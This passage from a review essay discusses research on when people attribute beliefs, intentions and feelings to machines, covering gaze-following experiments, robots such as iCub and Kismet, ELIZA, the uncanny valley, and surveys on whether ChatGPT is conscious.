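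Pfeiffer and colleagues ran five experiments with about 130 people and told them different things about the supposed partner. When participants thought the partner knew nothing of their task, they answered "human" more often if the face followed their gaze more. When they thought the partner was trying to help them, they also tended to answer "human" if the face looked away every time. When they thought the partner was trying to trick them, the amount of following made no difference. The patterns for the unaware and the helpful partner remained when participants added up numbers during the exchanges, which suggests that people weren't relying entirely on deliberate strategies.

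The same eye movements led to different verdicts, depending on what participants thought the partner wanted. A face that looks away six times in a row could seem mechanical, or like a helpful person sending the clearest signal available. Participants had to assume a goal before they could interpret the behavior, which supports the complaint that a judge who knows nothing about a witness has trouble interpreting it. But this isn't evidence against typed text in particular, because the judges here could see a face and its eyes. Pfeiffer and colleagues asked only who controlled the face, not whether a program could want to help.

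In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) used a humanoid robot, the iCub, that participants could see. Two people in separate rooms each sat beside an iCub and shared a simple task with it. For example, one partner pressed a button for red shapes and the other for green. Sometimes the person in the other room controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes a program did. The program's reaction times stayed within the human range but were not distributed as human reaction times are.

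When a person controlled the robot, participants recognised this more often than chance would predict. When the program controlled it, they couldn't tell, and Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* reports that they guessed wrong more than half the time. Ciardo and colleagues conclude from the first result that people are sensitive to signs of humanness. But a general tendency to answer "human" could explain both results, since it would make participants right about the person and wrong about the program.

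The iCub is almost the reverse of an echoborg. Participants could see that the body was a machine's, and many still thought that a person was pressing the button. Seeing the witness's body therefore needn't reveal the witness's identity. If a person in another room is controlling the body, seeing it may not even help the judge locate the mind.

Other studies test more directly what people think a machine sees or intends. In *Human-like interactions prompt people to take a robot's perspective*, Ye, Minato and colleagues (2023) put two neutral-looking androids on opposite sides of a table, so that each had a different view of it. One had behaved more sociably towards the participant beforehand. This sociable behaviour prompted people to take a robot's point of view. *Beyond human-likeness* likewise concludes that attributing mental states to a robot depends more on how social it seems than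 on how human it seems.

Appearance still makes some difference. In *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction*, participants watched people, human-like robots and a triangle turn towards objects, and said what each was looking at or why. They were generally quicker to work out what a person was looking at or about to do than what a robot or the triangle was. The robots' appearance seems to have slowed participants down, but it didn't prevent them from answering.

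A witness can also be sociable in writing, even though it can't turn towards the judge. For example, it can remember what the judge said about her sister and ask how the sister is.

### Unease at human-like machines

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it looks more human, until it looks almost human but slightly wrong. Their liking then drops sharply, and recovers only when they can no longer tell the robot from a person. He called this drop the uncanny valley.

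Corti and Gillespie review evidence that people notice very small faults in an android, such as eyes without a wet shine. In one study they cite, people considered the most lifelike androids more human than less lifelike robots, but also more threatening. They also cite brain imaging that suggests a robot that looks human but moves mechanically violates people's expectations.

The echoborg experiment with unsuspecting participants removes these physical faults, since the body was a real woman's. People were still less comfortable with her than with the same chatbots by text (3.4 out of ten against 5.5), though they did not find her any eerier. Corti and Gillespie think people expect more understanding from someone sitting in front of them, and so feel the failures more. She also paused for an average of four to six seconds before replying, depending on the chatbot, and a pause like that is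 harder to ignore in person than on a screen.

People who feel uneasy about a machine may still attribute a mind to it. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* reports that people find an AI uncanny when it seems to have experiences, and that they react badly when it expresses empathy they don't think it can have. A visitor who backs away from a weeping android may be disturbed because it seems sad. That impression conflicts with what she believes about machines, and she hasn't yet decided which to trust.

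People's reaction to a machine's appearance is a poor guide to whether it has beliefs, because new glass eyes could change the reaction. This supports Turing's decision to hide the machine's appearance from the judge.

### Which revelations raised attribution

The table compares what people saw or believed, with the measure that came closest to attribution in each case.

| What people saw or believed | Source | Change | Measure |
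|---|---|---|---|
| A woman speaks a known chatbot's words | Corti and Gillespie | Raised | Rated human-likeness |
| A woman speaks an unsuspected chatbot's words | Corti and Gillespie | No reliable change | Rated human-likeness |
| The opponent looks and moves more like a person | Krach and colleagues | Raised | Rated intelligence, brain activity |
| The opponent is human | Abu-Akel and colleagues | Raised in two regions | Brain activity |
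| The opponent works out its moves | Abu-Akel and colleagues | Raised more widely | Brain activity |
| An AI wrote the message | Yin and colleagues | Lowered | Feeling heard |
| An AI is giving support | Raveendhran and Foulk | Lowered | Fear of a bad opinion |
| The face follows one's gaze | Pfeiffer and colleagues | Raised, or no change with a competitive partner | Votes for "human" |
| The android behaves sociably | Ye and colleagues | Raised | Taking its point of view |

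The AI labels mostly weakened the impression that someone cares or is passing judgement. They had much less effect on the impression that an opponent is planning, as the students showed when they thought they were playing against an artificial intelligence. *Robots As Intentional Agents*, a review of research on robots and the brain, similarly reports that people seem willing to treat robots as able to plan and act but are reluctant to credit them with feelings. If witness X turned out to be a machine, the judge might stop believing that X was pleased to hear from her but still believe that X was trying to win.

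## What people attribute to machines they know to be machines

Anyone who opens ChatGPT knows that a program will answer. Chatbots therefore keep the text channel of Turing's game but reveal the machine's identity, one of the five things the game hid. In February 2026, about half of the 5,119 American adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) used chatbots. If people attributed mental states to machines only when they mistook them for humans, these users would attribute none to chatbots.

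### ELIZA and the secretary

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. The program ranked the key words in a typed sentence, then compared the sentence with templates for the highest-ranked one. One template picked out whatever came between "you" and "me". If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program put "hate" into a stored frame and replied "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no key word, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The anthropologist Webb Keane, in Literary Hub's *How to Pass the Turing Test*, says the program had fewer than 400 lines of code.

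In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can plausibly act as if they know nothing about the world. Weizenbaum gave the example of a patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in saying this, rather than that the therapist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users likewise attributed a purpose to its remarks, although it had none.

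Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that once someone explains a program's workings in plain enough language, it loses its magic and people see a mere collection of procedures. A story he told ten years later seems to suggest otherwise. His secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, started typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) quotes Weizenbaum's description of such reactions as "powerful delusional thinking".

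The two remarks are compatible. The secretary knew ELIZA was a program, but you can watch somebody write a program for months without learning how it works. "Delusional" also seems too strong. People want privacy when they write in a diary, though they don't think the diary understands them. Her request shows that she was willing to confide in ELIZA despite knowing it was a program, but not whether she thought it understood her.

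*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Weizenbaum changed Turing's question. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to converse like a person. Weizenbaum, who had already published an article called "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent", built a very simple program to find out whether people would attribute intelligence to it anyway. Their tendency to do so became known as the ELIZA effect. Gonçalves contrasts it with the "AI effect", in which people think a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, then decide that it never did. We can't tell which of these mistakes people are making, if either, by counting how many of them attribute a mental state to a machine.

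### What the surveys asked

The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published an early survey about language models in 2024. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 300 people in the United States said how often they used AI, read a short description of ChatGPT, and answered questions about its mental states. Sixty-seven per cent saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious.

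In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) report asking a new sample of 410 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences. Answers ranged from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly yes). Forty-three per cent chose 1, compared with 33 per cent in an earlier survey that asked the same question. The other 57 per cent often chose only slightly higher numbers, since the median answer was 6 and the average was 21.5.

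Peters nevertheless cites the 2024 survey as showing that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious. If the answers in that survey were similarly distributed, many of its 67 per cent were only declining to rule consciousness out, since a low rating, such as 6 out of 100, is not a claim that ChatGPT is conscious.

Far fewer people say yes when asked more bluntly whether some current AIs are sentient. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17 per cent of Americans think so, practically the same as the 18 per cent in 2021. "Sentient" may suggest pleasure and pain more than "conscious" does. Sentience Institute also used nationally representative samples, whereas Colombatto and colleagues recruited people through Prolific. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found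 substantial differences when they gave the same AI survey to both kinds of sample. The exact percentages from Prolific are therefore less reliable than comparisons between one mental state and another.

### Knowing without believing

Those comparisons are more informative about intentional states. Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear, pleasure and hope. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of computing to rate language models in general on 40 capacities. Capacities that tended to receive similar ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional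 and physiological.

The two teams used different scales, so the table shows their averages converted to a common scale from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 100 (the highest).

| Group of capacities | Survey | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Colombatto and colleagues | 59 |
| Cognitive | Chen and colleagues | 60 |
| Experience | Colombatto and colleagues | 11 |
| Emotional | Chen and colleagues | 13 |
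| Physiological | Chen and colleagues | 2 |

People who know they are dealing with a machine readily say that it knows, remembers and reasons, but mostly deny that it feels anything. The research teams' findings agree closely on this, given that the teams asked about different capacities.

In Chen and colleagues' results, knowing things belongs to the cognitive group, but holding beliefs and having intentions belong to the emotional group, along with having free will and being self-aware. In a second survey, of 604 people in August 2025, five emotional capacities, including beliefs and intentions, averaged 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while five cognitive capacities, including knowing and remembering, averaged 5.2. These participants seem to have thought that a language model could know a great deal but believe very little. Philosophers would not expect this, since they usually hold that anyone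 who knows that the museum shuts at five also believes it.

People who gave machines high scores for knowing may have taken "beliefs" to mean convictions, as participants in Weisman and colleagues' study perhaps did. They may also have used "knowing" loosely to mean having information available. In either case, the high scores for knowing shouldn't be read as high scores for belief. Colombatto and colleagues' list can't settle the matter, because it included neither believing nor wanting.

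In announcing the 2024 survey, the University of Waterloo connected consciousness with the ability to plan and act intentionally. Participants in the later survey connected the two only weakly. Their ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness were much more closely related to their ratings of its emotions than to their ratings of its intelligence. People can evidently attribute planning to a machine without thinking it is conscious.

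Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether the ratings were related to behaviour. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each one, they saw an answer that was presented as ChatGPT's but really came from earlier participants, and they could then switch. When the answer differed from theirs, people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often, while those who rated its capacity for experience higher switched slightly less often.

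This suggests that participants meant their intelligence ratings, since they relied on the machine more when they rated it more highly. But people also rely on calculators without thinking that calculators know anything. To follow ChatGPT's advice about Colombia, participants only had to expect it to be usually right.

### Familiarity and technical knowledge

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that in a survey of Americans, apparently Colombatto and Fleming's, people more familiar with AI systems were more inclined to attribute consciousness to them. This correlation can't show that using a chatbot makes people see a mind in it, because people who already find chatbots lifelike may enjoy them more and use them more often.

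Colombatto and colleagues cite a study in which reading as few as three answers from a language model led people to credit such systems with more mental capacities. Chen and colleagues found that contact with a model can also lower attribution. Some participants in their second survey first answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was completely banned. Among participants who had just watched a video presenting language models as tools or as companions, those who had used Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who hadn't.

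So the effect of familiarity probably depends on what people see the machine do. It may seem cleverer than expected after three good answers and less clever than expected after eight unreliable ones.

Changes over time don't support a simple link between using AI and attributing mental states to it either. Sentience Institute found that more Americans saw AI as having emotions and feelings in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, than in 2021. The rise was modest, and only nine of the 93 comparisons between those years were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about five at the usual threshold. By 2026 the share of Americans who saw AI this way had fallen back to its 2021 level, although far more people were using AI. The ratings Chen and colleagues collected for the same five cognitive capacities also fell, from 5.6 in November 2024 to 5.2 in August 2025, but they screened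 the two groups differently, and half of the later group may have been thinking of Theta.

Technical knowledge is easier to test, because an experimenter can supply it. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch no video or one of three, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third as companions. The machine video had no detectable effect on the mental capacities that participants attributed to the models, although Weizenbaum's remark about unmasking suggests that it would lower their ratings. The tool video had no detectable effect either. The companion video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities, and did so again nine months later.

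Chen and colleagues assigned the videos at random, so the companion video must have caused the increase. The machine video's lack of effect is harder to interpret. Emotional ratings were already too low to fall much further, though cognitive ratings had plenty of room to drop. Five minutes may also be too short to produce the kind of understanding Weizenbaum had in mind. But viewers of the machine video did take in some of the explanation, because they were especially reluctant to accept Theta's self-contradictory answers. They agreed with 57 per cent of these, compared with 87 per cent of its consistent ones. They also felt more positive about language models than people who had seen no video, contrary to what Turing's remark about "base" mechanical methods would suggest.

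Deeper expertise may matter more. Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. This doesn't show that learning how chatbots work changed their minds, and expertise doesn't guarantee that view. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, based on how it discussed emotions, morality and itself, but Google rejected the claim. Chen and colleagues excluded people with a background in computing, so their results don't cover engineers.

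### What "it wants" means

A user might tell a friend, "It thinks I'm a vegetarian, so it keeps giving me lentils." She may mean that the chatbot has a belief about her, she may only be predicting more lentils, or she may be speaking figuratively. A questionnaire that asks her to rate the chatbot's capacity for thinking would record the same answer in all three cases.

Sandis and Harper (2021), in *The AI of the Beholder*, argue that the word "think" has loosened so much that people now apply it to the most basic machines. They read Turing's second forecast as a prediction that people would talk of machines thinking but mean something different by it. If they are right, the forecast could come true without anyone attributing more to machines than people did in 1950. They offer this as an observation about usage, not a survey result, but it would help explain the gap between knowing and believing.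 We say that a database knows a customer's address, but not that it believes the customer lives there. Researchers could test the idea by asking people to rate an encyclopedia or a search engine as well. If these also scored highly for knowing, we would learn little about minds from the chatbot's score.

Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that people might express when they say that ChatGPT is conscious, and thinks that much of his analysis applies to other mental states too. At one end is strategic pretence. The makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, advertise it as an "empathetic friend" but deny on a help page that it is sentient. A survey respondent may give whatever answer seems expected. A member of an online fan club may call the machine conscious out of loyalty, and a lonely user may imagine that it is conscious for the length of a conversation. Another person may treat it as conscious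 just in case, without judging that it is. Peters then turns to genuine beliefs, which range from reasonable ones to delusions.

Peters thinks some people who sincerely believe a machine is conscious are being reasonable. A newcomer who knows little about AI and meets a program that talks like a person has some grounds for thinking it conscious, because we ordinarily judge consciousness from behaviour. Peters doesn't consider the belief irrational as long as the newcomer would revise it on learning more. He treats the conversation as defeasible evidence of consciousness, much as Moor treated it as defeasible evidence of thinking.

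Many researchers who study robots have assumed that people can attribute a belief to a machine without thinking that the belief is real. They point to Heider and Simmel's triangles and to Dennett's intentional stance. According to a 2025 argument, this assumption is wrong, because attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot really has it. If John merely says that a robot believes the object in front of it is a toy horse, he could be joking. Treating the robot as if it had a mental state isn't enough either, because John might run away from a robot as if it wanted to kill him when he only thinks that it is out of control.

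The argument allows several positions short of full commitment. John might think that "the robot wants to turn left" is true because of something that isn't mental, such as a signal to its motor. He might regard the want as part of a story, or have no opinion. He might also assume the sentence is true in order to predict what the robot will do, as people accept a premise for the sake of argument. The user with the lentils could hold any of these views, and a researcher would have to ask her follow-up questions to find out which.

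*The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which concluded that people consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none, most of all when the systems use language and respond to what people do. If attribution requires commitment, these people are either contradicting themselves or not really attributing anything. Peters offers a further possibility, which he calls in-between belief. A user may sincerely deny that a chatbot has feelings and still feel guilty after insulting it, and there may be no simple answer to whether she believes it has feelings. Weizenbaum's secretary may have been in the same position.

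People may start describing a machine in terms of beliefs and goals for convenience, but the success of such descriptions can also become an argument for taking them literally. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that we can often predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with suitable beliefs and goals. Fodor argued that folk psychology predicts people's behavior so well because people really have beliefs and desires. If it also predicts chatbots well, perhaps they have beliefs and desires too.

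This success gives the user a reason to take her remark about the lentils more seriously, but a sceptic can explain it differently. A theatregoer can predict much of what the actor playing Hamlet will do from Hamlet's wish to avenge his father. The prediction works because the actor is playing a part, even though he has no murdered father to avenge. A language model trained to play a helpful assistant might be predictable for a similar reason. The conversation fits both explanations, so deciding between them would require examining the model's mechanism.

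### Astonishing words and an expressive face

Some users describe a reaction more immediate than a judgement about whether a machine has beliefs. *Noosemia*, by two engineers at the University of Rome "La Sapienza", names this reaction after the Greek words for "mind" and "sign". Noosemia happens when a generative AI system's fluent and surprising replies lead somebody to attribute intentions or an inner life to it. The effect is stronger because the user can't work out how the machine produced the reply. One example comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said he gave GPT-5 a question he didn't fully understand and sat back in astonishment at how good its answer was.

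*Noosemia* compares the user to somebody watching a conjuror, who knows that there is a trick and is still enchanted. This explains how attribution can survive a label reading "machine", since a user who reads the label still doesn't know how the trick works. The paper calls the fading of this impression "a-noosemia". There isn't enough evidence to link a-noosemia to the fall in attributions of feelings since 2023, as people got used to chatbots. Sentience Institute asked about AI in general and didn't measure astonishment, and *Noosemia* draws partly on its authors' own experiences and offers no way of measuring the phenomenon. The paper describes a reaction that many users will recognise, but so far it makes no testable predictions.

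*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people judged passages of dialogue with language models. Signs of self-reflection and emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make the model seem conscious, although the same sign could make a model seem more conscious to one person and less so to another. Given the weaker effect of knowledge, Altman's astonishment may have been closer to attributing intelligence than to attributing feelings, but text alone was enough to produce the impression in either case.

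A visible face doesn't guarantee similar success. In the 1990s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and encountered Kismet, a robot whose face could express calm, surprise, happiness and anger. As Keane retells it, Kismet performed impressively with its designer, but newcomers fared badly with it. Suchman's explanation is that conversation is joint work in which people constantly notice and repair misunderstandings, usually without realising it, and Kismet could do its share only with the people who had built it.

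Keane says that Kismet failed an emotional version of the Turing test. Nobody seems to have asked the newcomers what they thought it felt or wanted, so we don't know that they attributed less to it than its designer did. They might have thought it was sad and still not known how to respond. But the case counts against the idea that seeing a machine's face is enough to understand what it feels or wants, because the newcomers could see Kismet's face and still couldn't interact with it successfully. ELIZA had no face, but when a user typed something it couldn't match, the reply "Please go on" kept the conversation moving and left the user to fix any misunderstanding.
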